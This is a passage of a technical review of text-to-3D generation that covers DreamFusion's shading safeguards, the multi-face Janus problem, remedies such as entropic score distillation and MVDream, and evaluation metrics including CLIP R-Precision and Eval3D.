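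With DreamFusion's settings of 0.9 for the lamp and 0.1 for the ambient light, a white surface has a brightness of 1 when it faces the lamp and 0.55 when it is turned 60° away. The score now depends on the direction of the surface, and gradients through the surface normal n can reshape the density. At each step the program places the lamp at random, usually on the camera's side of the object. The bright areas on a squirrel with a full 3D shape move with the lamp, whereas a distant lamp brightens or dims a picture on a flat board evenly because every point on the board has the same normal.

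Random lighting only weakens the shortcut, because a good painting of a squirrel is still recognisable when slightly darker. The stronger measure is the textureless render, which replaces ρ with white everywhere. A painted board then becomes a blank rectangle, and only a change in density can make the render look like a squirrel.

After the first 1,000 of 15,000 steps, DreamFusion uses full shading with colour in 37.5% of renders, textureless shading in 37.5%, and the material colour without shading in the remaining 25%. The mixture is necessary because textureless renders provide no information about colour.

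Textureless shading introduced another shortcut. Normals that point away from the camera make a surface darker, and the optimisation used this effect instead of forming a sensible surface. Poole and colleagues added a penalty on visible normals that face backwards, but too strong a penalty smooths the surface too much.

### R-Precision with and without colour

Poole and colleagues also used textureless renders for evaluation. They calculated CLIP R-Precision on the 153 Dream Fields captions for both coloured and textureless renders. The table gives the results as percentages. Bold marks results where the scoring model was also used for optimisation, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

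| Pictures | ViT-B/32, colour | ViT-B/32, textureless | ViT-B/16, colour | ViT-L/14, textureless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1 | – | 79.1 | – |
| Dream Fields, published results | 68.3 | – | 74.2 | – |
| Dream Fields, Poole and colleagues' version | 78.6 | 1.3 | **99.9** | 1.4 |
| CLIP-Mesh | 67.8 | – | 75.8 | – |
| DreamFusion | 75.1 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 58.5 |

DreamFusion also scored 46.6% on textureless renders with ViT-B/16 and 79.7% on coloured renders with ViT-L/14, compared with 74.5% for CLIP-Mesh.

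The most informative comparison is between DreamFusion and the team's own version of Dream Fields, which combined CLIP guidance with DreamFusion's 3D representation. On coloured renders, CLIP ViT-B/32 picked the correct caption 78.6% of the time for the CLIP-guided version and 75.1% for DreamFusion. The CLIP-guided version also scored higher than the real photographs. Without colour, it scored 1.3% and DreamFusion 42.5%, while picking one of the 153 captions at random would be right about 0.7% of the time. An evaluation on coloured renders alone would therefore have wrongly ranked the CLIP-guided version above DreamFusion, although CLIP could recognise almost nothing in its shapes.

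Poole and colleagues say that DreamFusion beat both older methods on coloured renders, which is true of the published results but not of their own stronger version of Dream Fields. The test conditions also differed slightly, because DreamFusion's scores come from a camera elevation familiar from training and are averaged over several directions. It is unclear whether the team's CLIP version trained on textureless renders. If it didn't, some of the gap in the textureless scores comes from the training renders rather than the switch to a diffusion prior.

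### Adding the safeguards one at a time

Poole and colleagues then removed DreamFusion's main components, added them back one after another, and scored each version with ViT-L/14 on unlit colour, fully shaded and textureless renders. They illustrated the results with the prompt "A bulldog is wearing a black pirate hat."

DreamFusion reports that its simplest version scored highest on unlit colour renders, although that version's bulldog had several faces and flat geometry. The version with the best proxy score therefore had geometry that was plainly among the worst.

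DreamFusion first widened the range of camera positions, then added view-dependent prompts, which append words such as "front view" or "back view" to the caption according to the camera's position. These changes improved the overall shape of a bulldog in a black hat, but its surface was still too rough to look good when lit. Random lighting smoothed much of the body but left the hat rough. Shading multiplies the light by the material colour, which is close to zero for black, so a black surface looks black whatever its normals are, and the score has almost no influence on its shape.

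Textureless renders fixed this by turning the hat white, but they also caused a new error. The skull and crossbones, which should have been a flat print, appeared as a carving in the hat, because carving was the only way to show the emblem without colour.

Over the series, scores rose substantially on textureless renders and by 12.5% on fully shaded renders. Even the complete system sometimes put an entire scene on one flat surface. Poole and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because many different 3D worlds produce the same 2D images.

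### CLIP as a judge of grey shapes

Textureless R-Precision is a better test of geometry than ordinary R-Precision, but it still depends on CLIP. The same DreamFusion objects scored 42.5% with ViT-B/32 and 58.5% with ViT-L/14, a difference of 16 points. On coloured renders, the two models differed by less than 5 points. The shapes were identical, so much of the 16-point difference must come from how well each model recognises grey objects.

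A low score can therefore have several causes. The shape may be bad, CLIP may be less accurate on grey renders, or the caption may depend on colour, as when it specifies red flowers in a vase rather than yellow ones. Real photographs provide a reference value for coloured renders, but the table has no equivalent for textureless ones, such as a score for grey renders of artist-made meshes. Without such a reference, we cannot tell how close 58.5% is to the best possible score.

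High scores can also be misleading. The carved skull and crossbones probably made the hat easier to recognise without colour, even though the carving was a mistake. DreamFusion also optimises textureless renders directly, so this test isn't independent of its training. The near-zero score for CLIP-guided objects is more reliable evidence than DreamFusion's exact score. CLIP recognised DreamFusion's grey shapes often enough that an inability to recognise grey renders can't fully explain the near-zero score.

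### Shape first, colour afterwards

Later developers tried to remove the trade-off by settling the shape before adding any colour. *Fantasia3D* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from an ellipsoid, or from a rough model supplied by the user, and adjusts a deformable grid from which it extracts a mesh. In the geometry stage it renders only a normal map, an image whose colours encode the direction the surface faces at each pixel. It passes this map to Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and applies SDS. The object has no colour at this stage, so painted detail can't raise the score. A second stage keeps the shape fixed and optimises the material.

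The second stage brings back some faked relief, because one part of the material model tilts the normals used for lighting without moving the surface. Chen and colleagues describe this as adding geometric variation. The technique is routine in games and looks convincing from the front, but the object's outline stays smooth, and a 3D print of the mesh would lack the detail. The results of separate stages can also be mismatched. *HumanNorm*, a 2023 paper on generating human figures, reports that Fantasia3D's textures may not line up with its geometry, although it makes this comparison to promote its own method.

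Stable Diffusion may also score normal maps unreliably, because it was trained mostly on ordinary pictures. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *RichDreamer* that this mismatch makes Fantasia3D's optimisation unstable and often forces users to choose a suitable starting shape. They trained a diffusion model on normals and depth, the distance from the camera to each point. Since no large collection of such data existed, they used other networks to estimate both from LAION-2B, a dataset of captioned web images. They then fine-tuned the model on exact normals and depth from about 270,000 3D objects.

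The estimated training data may still confuse pictures with geometry. A network that estimates normals from a photograph can mistake a printed picture for relief, as happened with the juice carton in Nabla-R2D3, and a prior trained on its output could learn the same mistake. Fine-tuning on exact data should reduce this risk, but only for objects like those in the 3D collection. The prior also has trouble with everyday scenes. *3DIS* (2024) needed a text-to-depth model, found that RichDreamer's depth maps often omitted whole objects, including a cot and a man named in the prompts, and chose a different model.

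Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) named the failure "flat geometry collapse" in *MetaDreamer*. Their system first generates a picture from the prompt and estimates its depth with another network. It then rewards the NeRF for producing depth that correlates with this estimate. Correlation is useful because the two depth scales need not match. The depth term applies only to the reference view, while a separate model trained on 3D objects guides the other sides. In the second stage, a text-to-image model refines texture and geometry together, so the method doesn't fully separate the two.

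*Direct2.5* (2023) avoids much of the optimisation. It generates normal maps of several views, builds a shape from them and then generates colour images that have to match those normals. Texturing had become a research area of its own by June 2026, when *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) surveyed the field. Several systems in the survey start from a given shape. One of them, DreamMat, uses normal and depth maps to keep the material consistent with the geometry.

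Current feed-forward generators such as TRELLIS also determine the coarse shape before the texture, and they learn it from 3D data. A flat board with a squirrel on it would match few of their training examples, so they should rarely collapse completely into flat geometry as DreamFusion did. Finer detail is less certain, since a generator can still paint the buttons on a coat or the grooves in a column into the texture instead of modelling them. How often the generators of 2025 and 2026 do this is an open question. An easy test would be to compare their coloured and textureless renders, preferably with artist-made meshes as a reference and a judge other than CLIP.

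## The Janus problem: objects with several faces

Optimising with textureless renders encourages real relief but doesn't ensure that each feature is in its proper place. The Janus problem, named after the Roman god with two faces, can therefore still occur. Dogs made by score distillation often have a second face on the back of the head, modelled as solidly as the first. Other features can be duplicated too. Hong, Ahn and Kim (2023), in *Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, show earlier systems turning "a mug with a big handle" into a mug with several handles.

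### The missing camera term

Suppose the program renders an object from camera c and gets the picture x. The picture should look like the prompt y as seen from c, so the right quantity to raise is log p(x | y, c). By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | y, c) = log p(x | y) + log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | y)

The term log p(x | y), which an image diffusion model supplies, measures how likely x is as a picture of the prompt y, seen from any side. The term log p(c | x, y) measures how well the picture fits the camera c. For a picture of a dog's face, it is high if the camera is in front of the dog and very low if it is behind. The last term doesn't depend on the picture, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

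An ordinary image generator has no input for the camera position, so score distillation with the bare prompt applies the same scoring function to every view. If a frontal picture scores highest from the front, it also scores highest from behind. Adding "back view" to the prompt corrects this only weakly.

In an invented example, a correct dog has a similarity score of 0.32 from the front, 0.27 from each side and 0.24 from the back, which averages 0.275 over the four cameras. A dog with a face on all four sides scores 0.32 from every camera, so the wrong object has the higher average.

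Adding a weak camera term lowers the score of every misplaced face by 0.06, to 0.26. At the sides, this is below the correct view's score of 0.27, but at the back it is still above the correct view's 0.24. The best-scoring object now has exactly two faces, one at the front and one at the back.

The 3D representation does little to prevent the Janus problem, because a head with two faces is a possible solid. Hong and colleagues note that the views can all look reasonable, with smooth transitions between angles. In this respect the problem differs from the fog in Dream Fields.

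### Pose bias in the image model

One proposed cause is the image model's training data. People mostly photograph cats, dogs and each other from the front, and captions rarely mention the viewpoint. In *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP-based classifier to label 10,000 random images from LAION-2B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, as front, side or back views. Front views clearly dominated. The team calls this preliminary, and CLIP may itself be biased towards "front", since it was also trained on web images.

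Their second measurement is more direct. At each step, the diffusion model's guess at the noise implies a guess x̂ at the clean picture, and the SDS gradient is equivalent to

∇L_SDS = E[ w(t) · (α_t/σ_t) · (x − x̂) · ∂x/∂θ ]

Each update moves the render x towards x̂. Zhang and colleagues recorded x̂ throughout the optimisation and classified its viewpoint. Frontal views were overrepresented even though the cameras were spread evenly around the object. Spacing the cameras evenly therefore can't fix the problem by itself.

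Naming the view in the prompt helps only partly. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *RecDreamer* that generated images still lean towards frontal poses when the prompt specifies a different direction. Other words in the prompt can make this worse. In an example from Hong and colleagues, Stable Diffusion drew the back of a dog for "Back view of a dog", but "Back view of a smiling dog" shifted the image towards the front, because a smile is visible only from there.

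Jin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Diffusion Priors via 3D Attention for Consistent Gaussian Splatting*, examined the network's attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each region of the picture. Under a "back view" prompt, the word "squirrel" still activated frontal features in the regions where the distortions appeared. The paper's mathematical account is less convincing. It models the viewpoint as a mixture in which a share 1 − ε follows the requested view and a small share ε follows the training data. The odds of the typical view over the requested one are then at most ε/(1 − ε), which is tiny when ε is tiny. Yet the paper uses this model to explain cases in which the typical view dominates, which would require ε to be at least one half.

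### Maximising each view separately

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*, accept that the image model is biased but attribute the problem mainly to the objective. Suppose 70% of a model's dog pictures are frontal. Sampling from the model would produce a front view 70% of the time, while a procedure that seeks the most likely picture would produce one every time. SDS seeks the most likely picture, so it can turn a moderate bias toward front views into a front view at every camera angle.

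Their derivation starts from the divergence that SDS minimises. For one camera and one noise level, it splits into two parts:

KL(q(z_t | c) ‖ p(z_t | y)) = −E[ log p(z_t | y) ] − H[ q(z_t | c) ]

As in DreamFusion's derivation, q is the distribution of the noisy renders and p is the distribution of the image model's pictures. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is constant here because q(z_t | c) is a bell curve of fixed width, so only the first term affects the object. That term pushes each view separately towards the most likely picture.

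The remedy, entropic score distillation (ESD), pools the renders from all cameras into one distribution q(z_t) and rewards its entropy. If all views look alike, the pool is a single bell curve. If n views are clearly distinct, the pool consists of n separate curves and its entropy is higher by log n, which is about 1.39 for four views. Leaving out the weights on the noise levels, the new objective to minimise is

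J(θ) = −E[ log p(z_t | y) ] − λ · H[ q(z_t) ]

where λ sets the strength of the reward. Changing the object moves the renders and also changes the function log q, but the second effect averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one. The gradient is therefore

∇J = E[ w(t) · (ε̂ − λ · ε̂_all) · ∂x/∂θ ]

where ε̂_all is the noise guess of a second diffusion model that has learned from the object's own renders. SDS has the plain noise ε in that place. Subtracting ε̂_all pushes each render away from what the views have in common.

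Training the second model without telling it the camera proved unstable, and the gradients eventually exploded. Wang and colleagues avoided this with an identity. Up to a constant, J equals λ times the divergence for the pooled renders plus 1 − λ times the average divergence for separate cameras. This gives the update rule they actually use:

∇J = E[ w(t) · (ε̂ − λ · ε̂_all − (1 − λ) · ε̂_c) · ∂x/∂θ ]

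ε̂_c is the second model's guess when it does receive the camera position. At each step the program renders a random view, adds noise, updates the object with this formula, and then trains the second model on the same render, randomly including or withholding the camera.

With λ = 0, the rule becomes variational score distillation (VSD), the method behind ProlificDreamer. In a test on a statue of a dog reading the news, the repeated faces returned at λ = 0. Setting λ to 1 removed them but lost texture detail, and values around 0.5 gave the best compromise. On 120 prompts, human evaluators judged 15.0% of SDS objects successful, 19.2% of VSD objects and 55.8% of ESD objects.

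### Which diagnosis explains more

We can compare the diagnoses by imagining that only one fault is fixed at a time. If the image model had a perfect camera term, the most likely picture for a rear camera would show the back of the dog, and maximising each view separately would do no harm. The lack of entropy is therefore not enough to cause the problem. If the model instead drew all poses equally often but still ignored the camera, every camera would have the same function to maximise, and all the views could converge on the picture with the highest peak, even if it were only slightly higher than the rest. Pose bias determines which view repeats and maximisation determines how completely, but neither would matter much if the camera term were strong.

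The experiments suggest that both the objective and the image model contribute. In the test with λ, only the objective changed, and the repeated faces appeared under some versions of it but not others. Zhang and colleagues kept DreamFusion's objective and changed the image model. All five corgis made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 had repeated faces, compared with three of five made with version 2.1. Five corgis per version are very weak evidence, though, and the two versions differ in more than their pose bias.

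Any difference between views raises entropy, including a dog being red on one side and blue on the other. Rewarding entropy can therefore discourage four identical faces, but it doesn't determine what belongs on the back of the head. This may partly explain why 44% of ESD's objects still failed.

### Repairs to the prompt and the score

DreamFusion uses view-dependent prompts to supply the camera term in words. A few phrases must cover the full circle of camera angles, and the range assigned to each phrase may not match what people mean by it. Hong and colleagues halved the range of angles labelled "front view". They also used a language model to detect conflicts between the prompt and the view. For each word u and view phrase v, it estimates P(v | u)/P(v), the factor by which the word makes the phrase more or less likely. If the factor falls below a threshold, the program drops the word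 for that view. Dropping "smiling" is harmless for the rear camera, but dropping it for every view would remove something the user asked for.

This prompt debiasing removed the extra face from a smiling cat but left an extra ear, and it added one to a panda. The team therefore combined it with score debiasing, which clips each component of the image model's score to between −ψ and ψ. The score tends to be largest where the model's denoised picture differs most from the render, for example where the picture has a beak and the object doesn't. A low ψ suppresses such additions but makes objects pixelated. The overall shape forms early, so ψ starts low and rises during the run to let fine detail develop later.

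The baseline was SJC, a close relative of SDS. Of the 70 test prompts, 41 described things with a countable number of faces. Debiasing raised the number of these objects with the right count from 12 (29.3%) to 28 (68.3%), and a run still took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues compared the debiasing with their own method, ESD, and found that it worked for some prompts but less consistently than ESD.

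Zheng and colleagues tried to correct the bias at its source by changing the distribution that the optimiser aims for. If p(k) is the share of the model's pictures in pose k, and f(k) is the desired share, the corrected density is

p̃(x) = p(x) · Σ_k [ f(k)/p(k) ] · p(k | x)

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of pictures show the front, 20% a side and 10% the back, and the target is one third each. A clear front view then gets a weight of 0.48 and a clear back view 3.33, seven times as much. The method, called uniform score distillation, adds the gradient of the logarithm of this weight to the usual VSD update. It requires p(k | x), the probability of each pose given a picture, which a classifier estimates by comparing the picture with example images that the user provides for each pose. The classifier matches patches to tell left from right, and overall texture to tell front from back.

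Zheng and colleagues report fewer repeated faces, with rendering quality comparable to the baselines. But their reweighting can't create a back view that the image model never generates. The corrected density still doesn't depend on the camera, so it makes back views as acceptable as front views without determining which camera positions should show the back.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *DreamControl*, adjusted the cameras instead. They used CLIP to estimate how well the image model draws each view of a corgi, which gave 68.75% for the front, 4.75% for the sides and 26.51% for the back. They then placed the cameras in those proportions to match the image model, whereas uniform score distillation spreads them evenly. With evenly spread cameras, the corgi's extra legs grew along with the real ones. With the adjusted cameras, the extra legs appeared only after about 1,000 steps. They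 therefore also stopped early, once the object had a clear boundary, and used the outline of this coarse shape to guide a second stage that adds detail.

Another proposal is to use several cameras in each step. *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026) argues that single-camera updates leave the frontal bias unchecked, and averages the gradient over several views using the same total computation. This should make the updates less erratic. But for a given object, averaging over more cameras drawn from the same distribution does not change the gradient's expected value. The average still contains no term that compares one view with another, so any benefit has to come from steadier optimization.

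### Adding knowledge of 3D structure

Other methods give the image model more information about how the object should look from each camera position. Zhang and colleagues generate 20 back-view pictures for each prompt, keep the three that CLIP rates as the best match, and steer the network's internal features towards those of the chosen pictures. The share of faulty objects fell by about ten percentage points in each of three systems, but the lowest share was still 48%. The test used 124 prompts, but the percentages for two of the systems correspond to whole numbers out of 110, not 124, so some prompts may be missing from those results.

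Jin and colleagues combine the attention maps from many views on the 3D object, render them back to each camera, and penalise views that deviate from the result. They also strengthen the parts of the network that respond most to words about viewpoint. Across three systems, the share of objects with several faces fell from 35.6% to 17.8%. The share with several faces, extra limbs or similar faults fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

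3DFuse, the system from *Let 2D Diffusion Model Know 3D-Consistency for Robust Text-to-3D Generation*, gives the diffusion model explicit geometry. It generates an image from the prompt, uses an existing 3D model to turn the image into a rough point cloud, and supplies the diffusion model with a depth map of the cloud for each camera. In a survey of 102 people, its objects received 60.1% of the choices for 3D coherence, and two baselines split the rest. The guidance is only as accurate as the rough shape. Huang and colleagues describe a related failure in their own system, where a coarse shape looked the same from opposite sides and the second stage put a face on both.

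MVDream (2023) changes the image model more fundamentally by fine-tuning a diffusion model on renders of 3D objects from known cameras, so that it generates several views of one object together. Attention between the views lets each image depend on the others. The score therefore includes a camera input and a comparison across views, both of which were missing before, so a second face no longer scores well as a view of the back.

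In the test by Huang and colleagues, 3 of 30 MVDream objects had the Janus problem, compared with 11 for DreamFusion, 16 for Magic3D and 17 for ProlificDreamer. MVDream's drawback is that it relies on 3D training data, which is much scarcer than photographs and often cartoonish. Its textures were also rougher, and one object included a rainbow unrelated to the prompt.

The table gives the share of objects judged faulty.

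| Remedy | Test | Without | With | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and score debiasing (Hong and colleagues) | SJC, 41 prompts | 70.7% | 31.7% | Can drop words from the prompt |
| Entropy (Wang and colleagues) | VSD and ESD, 120 prompts | 80.8% | 44.2% | A second model to train, as in VSD |
| Feature guidance (Zhang and colleagues) | DreamFusion, up to 124 prompts | 72.7% | 63.6% | 20 extra images per prompt |
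| Shared attention (Jin and colleagues) | Three systems pooled | 35.6% | 17.8% | Extra attention maps during optimisation |
| Multi-view diffusion (Huang and colleagues) | ProlificDreamer and MVDream, 30 prompts | 56.7% | 10.0% | Retraining on 3D data, rougher textures |
| Coarse shape first (Huang and colleagues) | DreamFusion and DreamControl, 30 prompts | 36.7% | 10.0% | Two stages, about two hours |

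The rows don't show which remedy is best, because the prompts, image models and definitions of a fault differ between them. The two DreamFusion figures, 72.7% and 36.7%, show how much these differences matter. The failures in the entropy row may include faults other than repeated faces. The systems in the last two rows differ in many ways besides the remedy, and the MVDream row uses the worst of the three baselines.

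### Feed-forward generators

Repeated faces should be much rarer with feed-forward generators such as TRELLIS than with score distillation. These generators don't optimise each view separately, and nearly every dog in their training data has one face. It's unknown how much rarer repeated faces are, because the published rates come from score distillation and there seems to be no comparable count for the generators of 2025 and 2026.

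Zhang and colleagues say that two earlier fast systems, Instant3D and LGM, show similar inconsistencies because they build an object from a few views drawn by a fine-tuned image model. They don't report how often this happens in either system. In newer systems, the most likely weak point is the side that the input doesn't show. For example, a frontal picture of a dog doesn't show the back of its head, so a texturing step based on an image model could still paint a face there, even if the shape is correct.

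### When extra faces raise the CLIP score

Developers who report only an average CLIP score can miss the Janus problem or even reward it. In 3DFuse, an inconsistent scene scored higher than a consistent one, but this is only a single pair. Jin and colleagues measured the effect more broadly and found that objects with the Janus problem had an average CLIP similarity of 0.318, compared with 0.307 for all objects from the baseline systems. Similarity fell steadily from the front view to the back for normal objects but stayed high at several angles for objects with several faces, as in the invented example.

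The sample is small. The paper's percentages are consistent with 15 objects from each of three systems, 45 in all, of which 16 had several faces. If 0.318 is the average for those 16, the other 29 must have averaged about 0.301, and the real gap between the two groups is wider than the reported one.

But a higher CLIP score doesn't always mean more faces. After the repair by Jin and colleagues, similarity rose from 0.307 to 0.314 while the number of faulty objects halved. ESD also had both the best CLIP score and the highest success rate in its comparison. A repair can also improve textures and remove stray parts, which can raise the score by more than it drops when the object no longer shows a face to every camera.

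A higher CLIP score can therefore go with either more or fewer faulty objects. In the test by Huang and colleagues, ProlificDreamer scored 26.69 with 17 faulty objects, while MVDream scored 26.17 with 3. DreamControl also had 3 but scored highest, at 28.14. The team counted the faulty objects by hand and used CLIP only to check the match with the text.

Asking CLIP about the viewpoint doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues compare each render with a phrase such as "back view" and leave out the rest of the prompt. Within each system, this score rose when they added their remedy. Between systems, it ranked the three baselines in exactly the wrong order:

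| System | Faulty objects | Viewpoint score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LucidDreamer | 58.1% | 30.16 |
| Magic3D | 68.2% | 32.17 |
| DreamFusion | 72.7% | 32.85 |

The gains within each system are also weak evidence, because the remedy uses CLIP to choose reference pictures and discard poor matches. *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance* (2024), which also steers generation with CLIP, acknowledges that CLIP guides viewpoints only coarsely. Jin and colleagues suggest looking at how similarity varies around the object instead of averaging it. A drop towards the back is then a good sign, but a badly made back would cause the same drop.

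## Eval3D and other checks on geometry

An average CLIP score compares each render with the prompt, but not with the other renders. Other measures compare renders with each other, or compare an object's colours with its shape. Most of these measures need no training on human ratings, and some can locate faults on the surface.

### Counting faces by hand

The simplest check is to have a person look at each object from all sides and count the faulty ones. Huang and colleagues did this and call the share of faulty objects the Janus rate. Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues (2024) evaluated twelve systems using 100 prompts in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D*. Half of the prompts describe animals, and most of the rest describe things such as a typewriter. They also counted objects with missing or extra body parts, such as a corgi with three ears.

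Both teams tested four of the same systems. Fei and colleagues found Janus rates of 69% for DreamFusion, 69% for Magic3D, 78% for ProlificDreamer and 0% for MVDream. Huang and colleagues had found 37%, 53%, 57% and 10% on their 30 prompts. The order is nearly the same, but the rates differ by up to 32 percentage points, probably because the prompts, image models and definitions of a fault differed. Fei and colleagues also measured a drop from 69% to 64% with Perp-Neg, a remedy based on negative prompts, but this could be noise, because the standard error of a rate near 70% is about 5 points with 100 prompts.

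A yes-or-no count treats a dog with an extra ear like a dog with four faces. Zheng and colleagues therefore grade the fault:

R = (faces or bodies found − expected) + 0.5 × (limbs and tails found − expected)

A dog with two faces and five legs scores 1.5. As written, though, a missing leg cancels out an extra tail.

### Camera positions, neighbouring views and entropy

Hand counts are slow, so several teams have looked for automatic substitutes. *Let 2D Diffusion Model Know 3D-Consistency for Robust Text-to-3D Generation*, the paper behind 3DFuse, uses COLMAP, a program that works out camera positions from photographs by matching distinctive points between them. The test renders an object from 100 evenly spaced cameras at 30° elevation and gives COLMAP only the pictures. It then calculates the difference in recovered position between each pair of neighbouring cameras. Because the cameras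 are evenly spaced, the variance of these differences should be close to zero.

If an animal looks similar from the front and back, several camera arrangements fit the pictures, and COLMAP may return a wrong one. For one horse with repeated features, it placed all the cameras on the same side. Over 42 scenes, the average variance was 0.0870 for the baseline SJC and 0.0499 for SJC with 3DFuse. But the measure depends on how easily COLMAP confuses the views, which can also happen with a correct object. A plain vase should score badly because it looks the same from every side, while a dog with two clearly different faces might score well.

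Hong and colleagues introduced A-LPIPS, which needs no camera recovery. LPIPS measures the distance between two pictures using the internal activations of an image-recognition network. A-LPIPS averages this distance over neighbouring views, so the score rises when parts suddenly appear or change as the camera moves.

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*, applied A-LPIPS to 50 prompts with 120 views per object. Using AlexNet, ProlificDreamer scored 0.135, DreamFusion 0.076 and MVDream 0.072, where lower is better. DreamFusion and MVDream scored almost the same, although Fei and colleagues found the Janus problem in 69% of DreamFusion's objects and none of MVDream's. A solid second face comes into view as gradually as the first, so it adds little to the A-LPIPS score. The metric also penalises fine detail, which changes more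 between neighbouring views than a smooth surface does.

A pose classifier such as the one Zheng and colleagues built allows a third check. It labels each view as front, side or back, and the program calculates the entropy of the labels,

H = −Σ_k p(k) · log p(k)

where p(k) is the share of views with label k. Four evenly spaced cameras around a correct dog give one front, two sides and one back, so H is 1.04. A dog with faces at both ends gives two fronts and two sides, for an entropy of 0.69, and a dog with four faces gives 0. The maximum is 1.10, slightly above the value for the correct dog, so pushing entropy as high as possible would overshoot. Wang and colleagues propose related entropy measures for the quality and variety of the views.

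Entropy doesn't depend on which camera produced which label, so it wouldn't flag a dog whose views appear in the wrong order. The classifier also makes mistakes. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 0.74 out of 1. Zheng and colleagues also use their classifier to steer generation, so entropy calculated with it wouldn't be an independent test of their method.

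### Fei and colleagues' comparison of metrics

Fei and colleagues also measured how well the objects matched their prompts and how realistic they looked, so their tables show what the usual metrics miss. Reviewers rated each object's match with its prompt as good or poor, and the team calculated CLIP R-Precision as an automatic alternative. For realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares neural-network features of the renders with those of Stable Diffusion's pictures for the same prompts. They also used the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises each picture confidently and the set covers many classes.

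ProlificDreamer had the second-highest Janus rate of the twelve systems, but also the best Inception Score and the second-best R-Precision. MVDream, with no Janus cases, scored about 10 points lower on R-Precision. Reviewers' ratings of how well objects matched the prompt did not expose the fault either, since a dog with two faces is still recognisable as a dog. They rated 72% of ProlificDreamer's objects as good matches, and 78% had the Janus problem, so at least half had both a good rating and the Janus problem.

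The team concludes that R-Precision correlates well with the human ratings. Their published figures give a correlation of about 0.75 across the twelve systems. That supports using R-Precision for a rough ranking of how well systems follow prompts, although GSGEN ranked first on R-Precision and only sixth with the reviewers. A correlation across systems doesn't show whether R-Precision is reliable for individual objects.

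Their own system shows how the usual scores can improve while the geometry gets worse. Its first stage uses MVDream, and its second adds guidance from ordinary Stable Diffusion. The second stage raised R-Precision from 57% to 74% and improved FID from 94.2 to 79.5. But the share of good matches rose only from 76% to 78%, and the Janus rate rose from 1% to 6%. Five extra cases in 100 would be weak evidence alone, but the researchers also show six objects after 300, 500 and 1,000 refinement steps, and extra faces appear as the detail gets sharper.

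Besides imprecise view phrases, their failure analysis blames changes of posture, because the image model may draw the animal differently each time.

Fei and colleagues also tried to detect the Janus problem automatically. Their detector took the first frame of a rotating video as the front view and compared every other frame with it, using features from CLIP or DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. Frames near the start and end should resemble the first one, but a resemblance in the middle frames suggests a second face. The best accuracy was around 50%. Always answering "no fault" would have been right 54% of the time on the full set, because 46% of the objects across all twelve systems had the fault. The researchers suspect that the features don't represent parts such as eyes and noses well enough.

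### What Eval3D compares

*Eval3D* (Duggal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines several pretrained networks, each checking a different relation within the object. The idea is that in a good object, one kind of information should predict another. *Eval3D* calculates five scores from 0 to 100%, mostly from 120 renders taken around the object.

Geometric consistency compares colour with shape. The program calculates the surface normals directly from the 3D object. It also gives the colour render to Depth Anything, a network that estimates depth from a single picture, and converts the estimate into a second set of normals. The score is the share of pixels where

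arccos(n_object · n_estimated) < 23°

If a waffle's grid is painted on a flat surface, Depth Anything estimates ridges that the object doesn't have, and the score drops. This directly tests for the painted relief that DreamFusion tried to prevent with textureless renders, and it shows where on the waffle the ridges are only painted.

To measure semantic consistency, Eval3D finds each mesh vertex in the renders where it is visible and collects the DINOv2 features there. It calculates the variance of each feature across views, averages these variances for each vertex, and reports the percentage of vertices whose average is below a threshold. A patch that looks like syrup from one side and a jar from another has a high variance. Eval3D sets the threshold at the 70th percentile of a separate validation set, so a score near 70% may mean only that an object is typical of that set.

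This measure compares each point only with the same point in other views, which limits its ability to detect the Janus problem. A well-made second nose looks like a nose in every view that shows it, so the variance should be high mainly along the seam where two faces merge.

Structural consistency compares different sides of the object. Stable-Zero123, a diffusion model that predicts how an object looks from another angle, receives one render and generates the views at 90° intervals. DreamSim, a similarity measure fitted to human judgements of images, then gives the distance D between each prediction x̂ and the actual render x:

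score = max over inputs i of the average over views j of [ 1 − D(x̂_{i→j}, x_j) ]

One check uses Stable-Zero123 to predict another view of the object from a render, then compares the prediction with the actual render of that view. Given the face of a cat, the model should predict the back of a head on the opposite side. If the object has another face there, the prediction and the render differ. The check uses the renders at 0° and 90° as inputs and counts the better result.

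For text alignment, a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, such as "Is there a beagle?", and the vision-language model LLaVA answers them for 12 views. A question passes if LLaVA gives the right answer for some view and its neighbours. This rule allows for parts that are hidden from most angles, but a beagle with several faces would also pass unless a question covers the number of faces. The fifth score, aesthetics, uses GPT-4o or the reward model ImageReward, so it belongs with the judges trained on human preferences.

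### Agreement with people

Ten graduate students in computer vision judged the objects that six generators produced for 160 prompts. The table shows the percentage of the time that each metric agreed with the students and that the students agreed with one another. T3Bench and GPT-4V are earlier evaluation methods that rely on language models.

| Property | CLIP similarity | ImageReward | T3Bench | GPT-4V | Eval3D | Students with each other |
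|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric consistency | 43.6 | 44.3 | – | 46.9 | 83.0 | 86.8 |
| Semantic consistency | – | – | – | – | 68.0 | 83.1 |
| Structural consistency | 64.0 | 63.7 | – | 68.9 | 69.2 | 83.1 |
| Aesthetics | 62.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 85.6 | 87.4 | 83.8 |
| Text alignment | 74.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 72.8 | 88.7 | 95.4 |

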